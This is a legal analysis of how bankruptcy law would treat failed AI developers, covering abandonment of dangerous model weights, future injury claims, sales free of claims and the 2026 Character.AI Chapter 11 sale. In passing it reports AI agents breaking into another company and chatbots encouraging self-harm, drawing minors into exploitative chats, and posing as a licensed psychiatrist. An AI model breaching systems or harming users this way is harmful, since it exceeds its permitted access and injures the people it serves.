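
A trustee who liquidates a developer may hold a model that is too dangerous to release. Section 554(a) lets a trustee abandon property that is burdensome or of little value to the estate. Abandoned property normally returns to whoever has the right to possess it. In *Midlantic* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court limited the trustee's power to abandon property.

Quanta Resources had stored more than 470,000 gallons of oil contaminated with PCBs, a group of highly toxic chemicals, at sites in New York and New Jersey. The New York site was worth less than its mortgages, so the trustee abandoned it, removed the 24-hour guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. New York spent about $2.5 million making most of the site safe. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law "reasonably designed to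 protect the public health or safety from identified hazards". In a footnote, the Court called this exception narrow and limited it to laws aimed at "imminent and identifiable harm".

A failed developer might have an unreleased model that is very good at breaking into computer networks, and a trustee who can no longer pay the people who guard it. The first difficulty is finding a state law that abandoning the model would break. California's SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, which would help if the framework promised to keep the weights secure, but the law doesn't cover small developers. The harm is also less obvious than leaking oil because it depends on a stranger getting the files and deciding to misuse them, which a trustee would call speculative. A judge might be more willing to act if the model had already broken into another company, as OpenAI's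 agents did at Hugging Face.

Still, the case for restricting the trustee is in some ways stronger than it was in *Midlantic*. Justice Rehnquist's dissent argued that the state, once notified, could usually provide security itself. The state can guard barrels of oil, but guarding a file doesn't help once somebody has copied it. Even Rehnquist was willing to consider an exception for a real emergency that only the trustee could prevent, such as dynamite left on a furnace in a school basement. A trustee who holds the only copies of a dangerous model is in a similar position, and can make it safe cheaply by wiping the drives.

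A sale is a greater danger than abandonment, because capable weights are valuable and a trustee's job is to get the best price for them. *Midlantic* concerns abandonment, so a state would need another rule to stop a careless sale. The most useful recent case is the bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe, which wanted to sell the data of about 13 million customers. In *23andMe Holding Co* (2025), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri found that the Bankruptcy Code neither broadly overrides state limits on transfers by a for-profit company nor broadly requires the company to obey them. Older case law settled the question in favor of obeying them, including an Eighth Circuit decision that refused to let a trustee sell certificates in a farm cooperative without the consent of the cooperative's board.

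The judge nevertheless approved the $305 million sale to a nonprofit run by 23andMe's co-founder. The ABI reports that several states agreed not to oppose it in return for safeguards, including a permanent right for customers to delete their genetic data. The contract also allowed the buyer to acquire the reorganized company itself through a Chapter 11 plan. The data would then have stayed with the same owner, so the state laws on transferring it would not have applied.

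A state law against transferring dangerous weights to buyers who could not secure them would therefore probably bind a trustee who sold the files, but it might not bind a plan that sold the company holding them. Without such a law, regulators have to rely on the judge's power to refuse a sale or put conditions on it. In the Character.AI case, states have asked the court to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it, according to Jones.

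### When a claim arises

A reorganized developer is liable for whatever it does wrong after its bankruptcy case. If it keeps running a dangerous chatbot on its own servers and the chatbot hurts a new user a year later, the discharge offers little protection. The question is harder when a product released before the bankruptcy hurts somebody afterwards. Open weights are a clear example, because other people can keep running them after the developer is no longer involved.

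Whether bankruptcy frees a developer from liability for a later injury depends on when the injured person's claim arose. The Third Circuit at first used a very narrow test. In *Frenville* (1984), four banks sued a bankrupt company's accountants over its financial statements, and the accountants wanted the company to share the cost. The accountants had worked on the statements before the bankruptcy, but under New York law they had no right to payment from the company until the banks sued them, which happened after the bankruptcy began. The court held that the accountants' claim arose only when the banks sued, so the automatic stay did not apply.

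Under this accrual test, someone who has breathed asbestos but is not yet ill may have no claim. Other appeals courts refused to follow the test because the Code's definition of a claim includes contingent and unmatured rights. The full Third Circuit overruled it in 2010.

In *Jeld-Wen, Inc. v. Van Brunt (In Re Grossman's Inc.)* (Judge Sloviter, 2010), the Third Circuit held that a claim arises when a person is exposed to the product or conduct that later causes the injury. Mary Van Brunt had bought building products from the retailer Grossman's in 1977. Grossman's filed under Chapter 11 in April 1997, and the bankruptcy court confirmed its plan that December. Van Brunt developed symptoms of mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, in 2006, but under the court's rule her claim arose in 1977. The original rule covered exposure before the filing. In 2012 the Third Circuit extended it to exposure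 between the filing and confirmation, according to Alberto (2012), in *Third Circuit Extends Grossman’s “Claims” Test To Post-Petition, Pre-Confirmation Exposures*.

Some courts have looked instead at when the debtor acted. In *Grady v. A.H. Robins* (1988), a woman had used the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, before its maker filed for bankruptcy. The Fourth Circuit held that her claim arose before the filing and that the stay therefore applied, but it did not decide whether the company could discharge her claim.

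Taken literally, this conduct test would give claims to people who have never encountered the product. The Eleventh Circuit had to decide whether to allow such claims in the bankruptcy of Piper Aircraft, which had 50,000 to 60,000 planes in service in the United States when it filed in 1991. Some would eventually crash, and a prospective buyer of the business wanted money set aside for the victims. The bankruptcy court appointed a lawyer, David Epstein, to represent them, and he filed a claim for about $100 million, based on a statistical estimate of how many people Piper's existing planes and parts would hurt.

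The courts disallowed the whole claim. In *Epstein v. Official Committee of Unsecured Creditors*, Judge Black (1995) held that a person has a claim against a manufacturer only if something connects the two before the reorganization plan is confirmed, such as contact with the product or a purchase, and the liability rests on what the company did before it filed for bankruptcy. People who might one day be in a crash had no such connection to Piper. They therefore could not share in the estate, but Piper's discharge also could not release their claims.

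The Ninth Circuit uses a similar test and considers whether the claim was within the claimant's "fair contemplation" before the bankruptcy.

### People who had no notice

Even someone who has a claim may keep the right to sue. The Constitution generally requires notice and a chance to be heard before a court takes away a person's rights. Grossman's had announced the deadline for filing claims in a published notice that did not mention possible asbestos liability. Van Brunt was not ill and had little reason to think the notice concerned her. Sloviter therefore left the lower courts to decide whether the plan had discharged Van Brunt's claim. She suggested that they consider, among other things, whether Van Brunt knew she was at risk and whether the notice reached her.

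The need to give notice can be a serious obstacle for an AI developer. It can email registered users about a deadline for claims, but it cannot email a patient whose clinic will download its model next year, and a newspaper advertisement would not help that patient. The Fifth Circuit addressed a similar problem in *Lemelle* (1994), where a mobile home caught fire about two years after its maker's bankruptcy plan was confirmed, killing people with whom the maker had no known connection. The court held that the record did not show a discharge of the claims, because a debtor must at least be able to identify potential victims during the case and notify them. Notice became an issue again when General Motors sold its business in bankruptcy.

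### Open weights released before the bankruptcy

Suppose a developer releases open weights in year 1. In year 2, it files under Chapter 11, and the court confirms a plan that keeps the company in business. In year 3, a clinic downloads the model from a public website. In year 4, the model recommends a dangerous dose, and a patient who has never used the developer's service suffers kidney failure. A court would hold the developer liable for a defect that was already in the model at release.

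| Test | Did the patient have a claim in year 2? | Can the patient sue the developer in year 4? |
|---|---|---|
| Accrual (*Frenville*, overruled) | No, because the patient could not sue until year 4 | Yes |
| Conduct, taken literally | Yes, because the developer released the model in year 1 | Only if lack of notice prevents the discharge |
| Exposure (*Grossman's*) | No, because the model first affected the patient in year 4 | Yes |
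| Relationship (*Piper*) | No, because nothing connected the two before confirmation | Yes |
| Fair contemplation (Ninth Circuit) | Almost certainly not | Yes |

The patient should win under every test that a court is likely to use. Only the literal conduct test weighs against the patient, and Black observed that even courts that apply a conduct test assume some earlier connection between the debtor and the victim. Even under the literal test, the patient's claim would probably survive because the patient lacked notice.

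The result could change if the clinic was already using the model in year 1 and the bad dose damaged the patient's kidneys then, but the symptoms appeared only in year 4. The patient would be in Van Brunt's position and would have had a claim in year 2, so whether the bankruptcy discharged that claim would depend on notice. The same may be true of somebody whose medical records the developer put in the training data in year 1, if the model reveals them to an employer in year 4. *Grossman's* covers exposure to a product "or other conduct", which could include using the records for training.

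A stranger can therefore be better protected from the discharge than a customer. That makes some sense, because only the customer could have taken part in the bankruptcy. But the stranger's right to sue is useful only if the developer still exists and has money. If the developer liquidated in year 2, the money that might have paid for the treatment went to other creditors two years earlier.

### Trusts for future victims

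Asbestos companies faced this problem on a huge scale because people could become ill decades after exposure. Johns-Manville's 1986 reorganization plan created a trust to pay all victims, whenever their disease appeared, and the company agreed to provide at least about $2.5 billion over time. Congress built on this idea in 1994 with § 524(g), which lets a court bar asbestos suits against a reorganized company and send the claimants to a trust instead.

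The conditions are strict. Plaintiffs must already have sued the company over asbestos before it filed, and the company must be likely to face substantial further demands of uncertain size and timing. The court must appoint a representative for future victims and find that the arrangement is fair to them. At least 75% of the voting claimants whose claims would go to the trust must approve. The trust must treat present and future claims in much the same way. It must also receive part of its funding in the company's securities and own, or be entitled to own, a majority of the voting shares of the company, its parent or a subsidiary.

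AI developers cannot use § 524(g), because it covers only asbestos, but they could try to build something similar into an ordinary plan, as Piper did. Although Epstein's $100 million claim had failed, Piper's plan created a trust for people hurt in later crashes and barred them from suing the buyer over Piper's mistakes. Lerner reports in *Piper Aircraft Bankruptcy Court Gives Parties ‘Crash’ Course* that the trust ran for twenty years without the bankruptcy court's help. The plan did not protect the buyer from its own failures, and when crash victims alleged that the buyer had learned of defects after the bankruptcy and failed to warn pilots, the court let them sue. By the same reasoning, a company that buys a failed developer's model and discovers that it gives lethal advice should be liable for failing to warn of it. However, no statute like § 524(g) supported Piper's plan, so an AI victim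 who never agreed to a similar trust would have a better chance of challenging it than an asbestos victim would.

Setting money aside for future victims would also reduce what present victims receive. If the invented developer reorganized and the court recognized $500 million of future injury claims, the $280 million for unsecured creditors would be split among $1,680 million of claims, paying about 16.7 cents on the dollar. The present victims would get $167 million instead of $237 million. If the court left the future victims out, they could later sue a company worth about $400 million for $500 million, and the company might well go bankrupt again before most of them collected anything.

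The amount to set aside would be very hard to estimate. Epstein could work from an existing fleet of planes, and asbestos companies could use decades of medical records. Nobody has comparable figures for a model released last year that strangers can modify and run in private. A $50 million trust would pay 50 cents on the dollar if 100 people each lost $1 million, but 1 cent if 5,000 people did. Giving the trust shares as well as cash, as § 524(g) requires for asbestos, would help if the developer prospered.

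## Selling the business free of claims

A developer can separate its business from its liabilities without a discharge by selling the business under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, with a court order that the buyer takes it free of claims. The proceeds go to creditors in order of priority. The old company still owes its victims whatever the proceeds didn't cover, but it has nothing left to pay them with, and the buyer now has the models, staff and customers. Character.AI's maker has signed a contract for a sale of this kind.

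If the hypothetical developer's business sells for $400 million as a going concern, its victims receive the same $237 million as in a reorganization. The old company still owes them the other $763 million but has no assets to pay it.

General Motors is the best-known example. According to the Second Circuit's *In re Motors Liquidation Co* (2016), the carmaker filed for bankruptcy on June 1, 2009 and asked the same day to sell its business to a new company, owned mostly by the U.S. Treasury. The bankruptcy court heard more than 850 objections in three days, and the sale closed forty days after the filing. The old company, renamed Motors Liquidation Company, was left with about $1.2 billion in cash, a tenth of the new company's shares, and most of the old debts.

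### What counts as an interest in property

Under § 363(f) of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, a debtor may sell property "free and clear of any interest in such property" if any one of five conditions holds:

- other law permits such a sale
- the holder of the interest consents
- the interest is a lien, and the price exceeds the value of all the liens
- the interest is in genuine dispute
- a court could make the holder accept money in its place.

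An injury claim would easily meet the last condition because it is a claim for money. It is harder to see how it is an "interest in" the developer's property. A lender with a mortgage on a data center has such an interest, but a family suing over a chatbot has only a right to payment from the company, with no right to its servers or models.

Outside bankruptcy, a company that buys another's assets usually doesn't take on its debts, but courts make exceptions under the doctrine of successor liability, for example when the buyer is really the same company under a new name. Under California's broader rule, from *Ray v. Alad* (1977), a company that buys a manufacturer's business and keeps making the same product can also be liable for injuries from units the seller made. If such rules applied after a bankruptcy sale, the victims could try to collect the missing $763 million from the buyer.

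### Trans World Airlines and the broad reading

Trans World Airlines (TWA) used to put flight attendants on leave as soon as they became pregnant. In 1995 it settled two sex discrimination suits by promising ten travel vouchers for each covered pregnancy. About 2,053 women received an average of 25 vouchers each, and most saved them for retirement. TWA filed for bankruptcy in January 2001, and American Airlines bought nearly all its assets for $742 million. The court order approving the sale freed American from having to honor the vouchers and from liability for 29 pending discrimination charges.

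The Third Circuit upheld the order. Judge Fuentes (2003), in *In re Trans World Airlines, Inc.*, pointed out that § 363(f) treats a lien as only one kind of interest. He borrowed a definition from *Leckie*, a Fourth Circuit case about coal companies, under which an interest includes an obligation that arises from the property being sold. TWA employed flight attendants because it had invested in an airline, so in his view their claims arose from the airline's assets.

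That reasoning covers almost any debt a business can have. An AI developer could not have injured anyone with its models if it had none, so every claim for those injuries would arise from its property. But even the court in *Leckie* accepted that § 363(f) does not reach every right to payment.

Fuentes had a better argument, based on the order in which creditors are paid. The flight attendants were unsecured creditors. If they could also collect from American, they would do better than other creditors of the same rank, and perhaps better than secured lenders, who could be paid only from the sale price.

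Some courts read § 363(f) more narrowly. In *White Motor Credit* (1987), an Ohio bankruptcy court held that the section does not apply to people with injury claims, because they "have no specific interest in a debtor's property". The Code's wording supports this view, since § 1141(c) frees property dealt with in a Chapter 11 plan of "all claims and interests", while § 363(f) mentions only interests. But a narrow reading does not guarantee that victims can sue the buyer. In *New England Fish* (1982), a Washington bankruptcy court held that civil rights claims were not interests in property, but still let the buyer take the assets free of them because of the priority rules.

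Most bankruptcy courts now follow the broad reading, according to Troutman Pepper's *Successor Liability and Bankruptcy Sales* (2023), though some still leave successor liability to the law outside bankruptcy. Victims face another obstacle in the Third Circuit, which includes Delaware. Under that court's *Emoral* decision, a claim that the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller belongs to the bankruptcy estate, as Powers (2014) explains in *3rd Circ. Ruling Gives 363 Asset Purchasers More Security*. Injured people therefore cannot bring the claim themselves, and a trustee can settle it for the benefit of all creditors. Judge Cowen dissented because he thought the claim was inseparable from the plaintiffs' own injuries, the National Law Review reports.

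### The defect General Motors knew about

In May 2002, General Motors approved an ignition switch that had never passed its tests and that one engineer called "the switch from hell". A bump from a knee could turn it off while the car was moving, which cut the power steering and disabled the airbags. Reports of deaths had reached the company's lawyers by 2006. That year engineers decided to redesign the switch but kept its part number, which hid the change. By May 2009, staff considered the switch one of the two most likely explanations for the airbag failures. The company filed for bankruptcy days later and told owners of the affected cars about the sale of its business only through newspaper notices. The first recall came in February 2014.

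Owners and crash victims then sued the new company, which argued that the sale order barred their claims. Owners' economic losses alone came to an estimated $7 billion to $10 billion.

Judge Chin, writing for the Second Circuit, accepted that a sale can cut off successor liability, but only for a claim that flows from the debtor's ownership of the assets sold, arises from what the debtor did before filing, and belongs to someone who had some contact or relationship with the debtor by then. Claims by people who already owned the cars, or had already crashed in them, met all three requirements. Claims by people who bought a used car after the sale did not, because nobody could have identified those buyers in 2009. Claims over the new company's own conduct, such as later misstatements about safety, also fell outside the order.

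The court refused to enforce the order against victims of the faulty switch, even for claims the order covered. A debtor that knows of a claim, or would know with reasonable diligence, must notify the claimant directly. General Motors could have done so, because federal law requires carmakers to keep the names and addresses of first owners. Enforcing the order against people who had received only a newspaper notice would have violated their constitutional right to due process.

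The bankruptcy judge had thought better notice would have made no difference, since he had overruled everyone else who objected to the same term. Chin replied that the sale was a negotiated deal. State attorneys general had persuaded the new company to honor claims under "lemon laws", which protect buyers of faulty cars, without showing that the law required it to. Owners with billions of dollars in claims might have won a similar concession.

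Victims of a small AI developer would find that argument harder to make, because few would have as much leverage as General Motors' victims did. The Treasury owned most of the new General Motors, and each day of delay would have cost the old company more than $125 million. The court did not decide whether victims must show that notice could have changed the outcome.

General Motors (2017) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a good-faith buyer should lose its protection from claims because the seller failed to give notice. The Court declined to hear the case. The objection to removing that protection has some force, since a buyer may not know what the seller hid. But a buyer can inspect the records, offer less or insist on proper notice, and the victims can do none of these things.

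### A developer that has concealed safety incidents

Suppose a developer's safety team has listed 500 accounts whose users the company's chatbot encouraged to harm themselves. The company tells nobody, files for bankruptcy and sells the business after advertising the sale in two newspapers. It knew of the danger and had the users' email addresses, so under the General Motors ruling the sale order would not bind those users.

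To win, the 500 users would still have to prove their injuries and show that the law outside bankruptcy makes the buyer liable for the seller's wrongs. But the buyer would have paid for protection it did not get. Dechert's *General Motors*, a law firm's note on the ruling, warns buyers that they may be liable for debts the seller knew about but did not disclose. A careful bidder will ask for the incident logs, and may bid less if the developer has none.

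However, the protection for victims may be easy to defeat. *BowFlex Inc* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of New Jersey, August 2025) concerned adjustable dumbbells whose weight plates could fall off. The fitness company Bowflex filed for bankruptcy in March 2024 and sold its business to Johnson Health Tech for $37.5 million about seven weeks later. In June 2025, Johnson recalled dumbbells of a type that Bowflex had sold since 2004, and customers filed four class actions.

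Judge Altenburg ordered the customers to drop their claims over dumbbells bought before the sale. Bowflex had received 337 complaints about loose plates, but he held that complaints alone did not show that the company should have known of a defect. General Motors had known far more, through its engineers, its lawyers and a federal safety regulator. He therefore treated the four plaintiffs as unknown creditors, for whom newspaper notices were enough.

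He added that notice would have been adequate even if Bowflex had known of the claims, because the company had emailed more than 1.8 million customers about the sale. The email did not have to mention the defect or explain that the sale would end claims over it. This part of the ruling may matter most for AI, because a chatbot company can email every registered user for almost nothing, and few parents would guess that a notice about an auction could end their claim over what a chatbot told their child.

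A developer with a written report of the danger should not rely too heavily on this. Altenburg stressed that the record showed no known defect, and Chin wrote that General Motors "should have revealed those facts in bankruptcy." If the 500 users got only a generic email, their case would be stronger in New York than in New Jersey.

### Penalties, and a sale to the former chief executive

A sale can also prevent the old company's misconduct from increasing the buyer's penalties. In 2024, Texas sued the new General Motors for collecting and selling data about people's driving, which Texas said had begun in 2011. To increase the penalties, the state also cited misconduct by the old company going back decades. In October 2025, a New York bankruptcy court ordered Texas to strike those allegations. The court called this use of the old company's acts "a form of successor liability", as quoted in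 White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Orders Texas to Strike Allegations In State Data Privacy Suit*. Texas appealed, and in March 2026 it was still arguing that the bankruptcy court should have stayed out of the case, according to Sullivan's *Texas Says NY Bankruptcy Court Erred By Ruling On GM Suit* (2026).

If the ruling stands, it could help the buyer of an AI developer with a bad record. New York's RAISE Act, for example, sets a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations. A buyer could argue that the lower maximum applies to its own first violation, even if the seller had already broken the law three times with the same model.

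The buyer can even be managed by the person who ran the old company. RunItOneTime, a casino business, filed for bankruptcy in July 2025 and sold four card rooms in Washington state for $28 million to Maverick Gaming, a company managed by RunItOneTime's former chief executive and majority shareholder. About 220 of the workers belonged to a union, which had notice of the sale but did not object in time. In *In re RunItOneTime LLC* (2026), Judge Pérez of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to reopen the sale order, under which Maverick was not the old company's successor. He also wrote that the order "does not foreclose liability for Maverick Gaming's post-sale conduct."

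| Buyer | Protected from | Not protected from |
|---|---|---|
| American Airlines | TWA's vouchers, and discrimination claims up to the closing | Its own discrimination afterwards |
| New General Motors (ignition switch) | Old claims whose holders had proper notice | Victims denied notice, later buyers of used cars, its own misstatements |
| Johnson Health Tech | Claims over dumbbells bought before the sale | The court did not rule on its own later conduct |
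| New General Motors (Texas) | Higher penalties for the old company's acts | Penalties for its own use of drivers' data |
| Maverick Gaming | The old company's debts and duties to the union | Duties that its own later conduct creates |

### Running the same model after the sale

When a bad switch causes a car crash, the main wrong happened at the factory, so a court can tell whether it came before or after the sale of the carmaker's business. A chatbot company generates every reply on its own servers, so a buyer that keeps running a faulty chatbot is more like a company that buys a rival's buses and keeps driving them with bad brakes. If passengers are later hurt, they can sue the new owner for what it did after the purchase.

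So a new user whom the chatbot harms a month after the sale can sue the buyer directly, without relying on successor liability, even if the buyer has not changed the model. The defense that the seller made all the design decisions should fail, because whoever offers a service must take reasonable care over it. What counts as reasonable would depend on what the buyer knew and how long it had owned the model. A buyer that had the seller's test reports would have little excuse, while one that took over a week before the harm might fairly say it had not had time to run its own tests.

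It is less clear how much of the seller's history a jury could hear. In the Texas case, the bankruptcy court noted that the state had not used the old company's acts to show what the new one knew, which implies that the state might have been allowed to. A family could then probably use an old safety report to prove that the buyer had been warned, but not to punish the buyer because the seller had ignored it.

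Some injuries would begin before the sale and continue after it. Suppose a boy becomes dependent on a companion chatbot in the spring, the business is sold in June, and he dies in September. The buyer would argue that the harm was done by June, and that any claim over the spring should be brought against the seller, which would have no assets left. His family would do best to focus on what the chatbot told him after the sale, especially its replies when he wrote about suicide in August.

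The buyer is better protected when it does not run the model. Suppose a hospital installed a copy on its own computers before the bankruptcy, and the copy gives a patient a wrong dose after the sale. The buyer did not generate the output that caused the harm. If the patient had no contact with the seller before the bankruptcy, they are like the people who bought used cars, so the sale order would not bar the claim. But the patient would still need a legal basis for holding the buyer responsible, such as California's product-line rule or proof that the buyer learned of the fault and failed to warn the hospital.

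A court or an attorney general could ask the buyer to accept such claims as a condition of the sale. The new General Motors agreed to take on liability for accidents that happened after the sale closed, including those involving cars the old company had built. For a chatbot that runs only on the buyer's servers, this term would add little to the buyer's liability, because the buyer would be liable for most such injuries anyway.

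### Whether victims gain from these sales

The main argument for selling a business free of claims is that buyers pay more for it. Fuentes thought American might have bid less if buying the planes had meant taking on the discrimination claims, particularly since the federal agency pursuing them could not estimate their size. American made the only bid that met the auction rules, and the court expected that without it TWA would be broken up and some 20,000 jobs would be lost.

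Suppose a buyer would pay $400 million for the invented developer's business without the old claims. If a court left the buyer liable for $100 million of those claims, the buyer would offer $300 million. The victims would collect $100 million from the buyer and, if they could still claim their full losses from the estate, another $152.5 million from the sale price. That is about $15 million more than in a sale free of claims, all of it at the suppliers' expense. But if fear of further lawsuits led the buyer to cut its offer by another $20 million, the victims would end up slightly worse off than in a sale free of claims.

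Victims therefore have more reason to worry about the price and the process than about the buyer's protection itself. Creditors vote on a Chapter 11 plan after receiving a detailed disclosure statement, but they do not vote on a § 363 sale. The judge mainly asks whether the company has a good business reason for the sale, and families may have only weeks to find a lawyer and object. Once a sale to a good-faith buyer closes, § 363(m) keeps it valid even if an appeals court later reverses the approval, unless a court had put the sale on hold during the appeal.

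A founder with fresh money can get around the absolute priority rule by buying the business. In RunItOneTime, the company kept its former chief executive out of its side of the sale, and an independent committee supervised the process. Those steps help against favoritism, but a founder still knows better than outside bidders what an unreleased model might be worth. If outside bidders value it at $300 million and the founder rightly expects $3 billion, the founder can win the auction at a price that leaves the victims mostly unpaid.

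The sale also avoids the exceptions to discharge. A developer that reorganizes still owes the government certain debts for fraud, but if it sells the business instead, those debts stay with the empty seller. Government status alone doesn't protect a creditor from this, since a federal agency was among those who lost in the TWA case. Congress has made one narrow exception, in § 363(o), which keeps the buyer of a consumer loan subject to the borrower's claims and defenses, but it has made none for people injured by a product.

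## Character.AI's Chapter 11 case

The Chapter 11 case of Character Technologies is the first large test of an AI company selling its assets free of claims. The company makes Character.AI, a chatbot app that lets people create characters with their own personalities and talk to them. It wants to sell nearly everything it owns this way, but the court had not yet approved the sales in early December 2026.

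### The lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to Jones, her complaint alleged that a chatbot drew him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Google was a co-defendant. The case ended in a settlement, and the court dismissed it in October 2026, the same month the company filed for bankruptcy.

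Other plaintiffs alleged in a Texas federal court that the chatbots had harmful conversations with minors, according to Rijo's *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (2026). Pennsylvania sued in May 2026 over a bot that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist. Kentucky's attorney general has accused the company of failing to get parental consent for children under 13, using what minors told its chatbots to improve its model, and concealing that use.

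In 2025 the company stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots, as Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The change may reduce new injuries to children, but it doesn't affect claims over earlier conversations.

### Why the company filed

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on October 12, 2026, in case number 26-11603 before Judge Brendan Shannon. The company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It said in a court filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), that these costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had contributed to its shortage of cash.

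The company's investment banker, Adam Dunayer, told the court that the company had had financial and operational problems for several years. In August 2025 it hired another bank, which approached about 28 potential buyers and investors. They liked the product but told the company that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great." The search produced one proposal, which the company could not use.

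The lawsuits probably drove away a buyer or investor that might have saved the company. But it needed saving because it had spent more than it earned for years, and it might have failed without any lawsuits. Dunayer also had a reason to stress how few buyers there were, because his declaration was meant to persuade the judge that a short auction was enough. The case therefore can't show that liability alone would bankrupt a healthy AI developer.

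It is also unclear how much the company owes for injuries and how much liability insurance it has. Its list of the 20 largest unsecured creditors includes Pennsylvania and Kentucky, but a company can list a claim and still dispute it. Insurance could matter more to the families than the sale does, because if a policy covers their injuries, they would normally not have to share the payout with suppliers.

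Some creditors may get paid much sooner. According to Rijo's *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (2026), the company asked permission to pay up to $2.5 million of old bills from vendors that store its data and run its platform. Families with unsecured claims have the same legal rank as these vendors but lack the leverage that comes from being able to shut down the app.

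### The two sales

Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a perpetual license to some of the company's intellectual property and for some of the company's legal claims. Rijo reports that Disney paid $7.5 million of this before the bankruptcy and has hired most of the staff. The license is not exclusive, so the company can still sell the app and its models to somebody else.

That buyer is Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which the company named on November 14 as the opening bidder for everything outside Disney's license, at $10 million in cash plus some assumed debts. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs had been incorporated only the day before, and that Character Technologies asked the court to keep the name of the buyer's financial backer confidential. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*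 (Faisal, 2026) identifies the owner as Octave Fund I, a venture fund run by the New York firm Octave Advisors.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that Character.AI valued at more than $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). If the rest is debt that the buyer takes on, it benefits the creditors the buyer has chosen to pay, who are unlikely to include injured users.

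The two sales would bring in $37.2 million in cash on top of Disney's prepayment. Suppose the bankruptcy costs $5 million, there are no secured or priority debts, and the company owes $50 million to ordinary creditors and $100 million to injured people. Each creditor would then get about 21 cents on the dollar, and the injured people would get $21.5 million. At the opening bid of $10 million for the app, they would have gotten $11.7 million. The debts are invented, but the example shows how much victims can gain from a competitive auction.

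The auction offers some support for the argument that buyers pay more when a court order frees them from old claims. Before the bankruptcy, 28 potential buyers and investors produced only one proposal, which was unusable. In the court-run sale, the app's cash price more than doubled in 17 days. But the bank that ran the earlier search was looking for someone to buy or finance the whole company, perhaps at a much higher price, while bidders in bankruptcy could pick the assets they wanted and expect a bargain.

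### The term on "user interactions"

Smirks and Pangs signed its contract on November 16. According to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026), the contract requires a court order finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" with Character.AI before the sale closes. The order also must not impose obligations that the buyer has not agreed to.

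Those words cover almost every way a chatbot can injure its users, because it affects them through conversation. They would cover a suicide that followed months of chats, or bad medical advice from a bot posing as a doctor. They would also cover injuries to children, although the company says it will not transfer accounts of users under 18. A boy's chats and his family's claim would stay with the old company, while the model he chatted with would go to the buyer.

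For conversations before October 12, the term probably gives the buyer little beyond what it could already get under the Third Circuit's TWA ruling, which binds courts in Delaware.

It is harder to say whether a buyer would be protected from claims over conversations between the filing and the closing. The app has kept running, and the company expects to close the sales around December 31, about 80 days after it filed. The Second Circuit's General Motors test would not protect a buyer from these claims, because it covers only claims that arise from what the debtor did before filing. But the Third Circuit, which includes Delaware, approved an order in the TWA case that covered claims up to the closing, so the buyer has a good argument there that it is protected.

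A user hurt during those 80 days might do better to claim against the old company. In *Reading Co. v. Brown* (1968), a fire spread from a bankrupt company's building because the people running the company for the court were negligent. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the neighbors' losses counted as costs of the bankruptcy, which rank ahead of ordinary unsecured claims. By the same reasoning, somebody a chatbot hurt in November could receive full compensation, while somebody it hurt in September gets 21 cents on the dollar.

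The term does not protect the buyer from claims over conversations after the closing, and the buyer may struggle to claim it had no warning of the danger. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the attorneys general say the data for sale include risk scores for users the company had flagged. If some of those scores measure the risk of self-harm, the buyer will know from the first day which users may be in danger.

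### Whether users had proper notice

The buyer's protection may be vulnerable because of how the company told users about the sale. The company says it has had about 163 million users and does not consider them creditors entitled to notice. It therefore planned to inform them through its blog and links in its app, and told the court that even emailing them all would be "cost-prohibitive", Rijo reports.

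That is hard to believe. Large email services charge roughly 10 cents per thousand messages, so 163 million emails would cost about $16,300. A professional claims agent would charge more, but the company was trying to raise tens of millions of dollars. Most users surely have no injury claim, but those who were hurt are creditors whether or not the company considers them so, and its risk scores might help it find some of them.

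The blog post *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) appeared on November 5. It announced that the company wanted to sell its assets free and clear of all claims, and gave people until November 18 to object. But the contract with the "user interactions" term, which mattered most, became public only on November 16. A parent who read the post on the first day would have had 13 days to find a lawyer and object to the sale, but only two to object to that term.

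Bowflex emailed its customers about its sale. If Character Technologies emailed none of its flagged users, those users would have a better argument than Bowflex's customers that the order does not bind them. The General Motors ruling would support them, but it is not binding in Delaware, and they would still need to establish successor liability.

Judge Shannon had scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8. Whether the term on "user interactions" will stay in the contract is undecided until he signs an order. The wording may also have changed at the auction, since the parties had reserved the right to amend it.

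### The dispute over users' data

The states have fought mainly over what the buyer may do with users' data and how it must run the app, questions largely separate from who pays people already injured. On October 14, 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any sale had to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They set nine conditions for a buyer. The company's draft contract included none of them, as Rijo reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). The judge had already indicated he would overrule objections to the auction rules.

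Forty-two attorneys general objected on November 20 to the sale to Smirks and Pangs. According to Hong, their main arguments were that state law bars the company from selling users' personal information, especially sensitive chats and chats by minors, and that the app cannot change hands without the safeguards that state laws on consumer protection and companion chatbots require. The user data came from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

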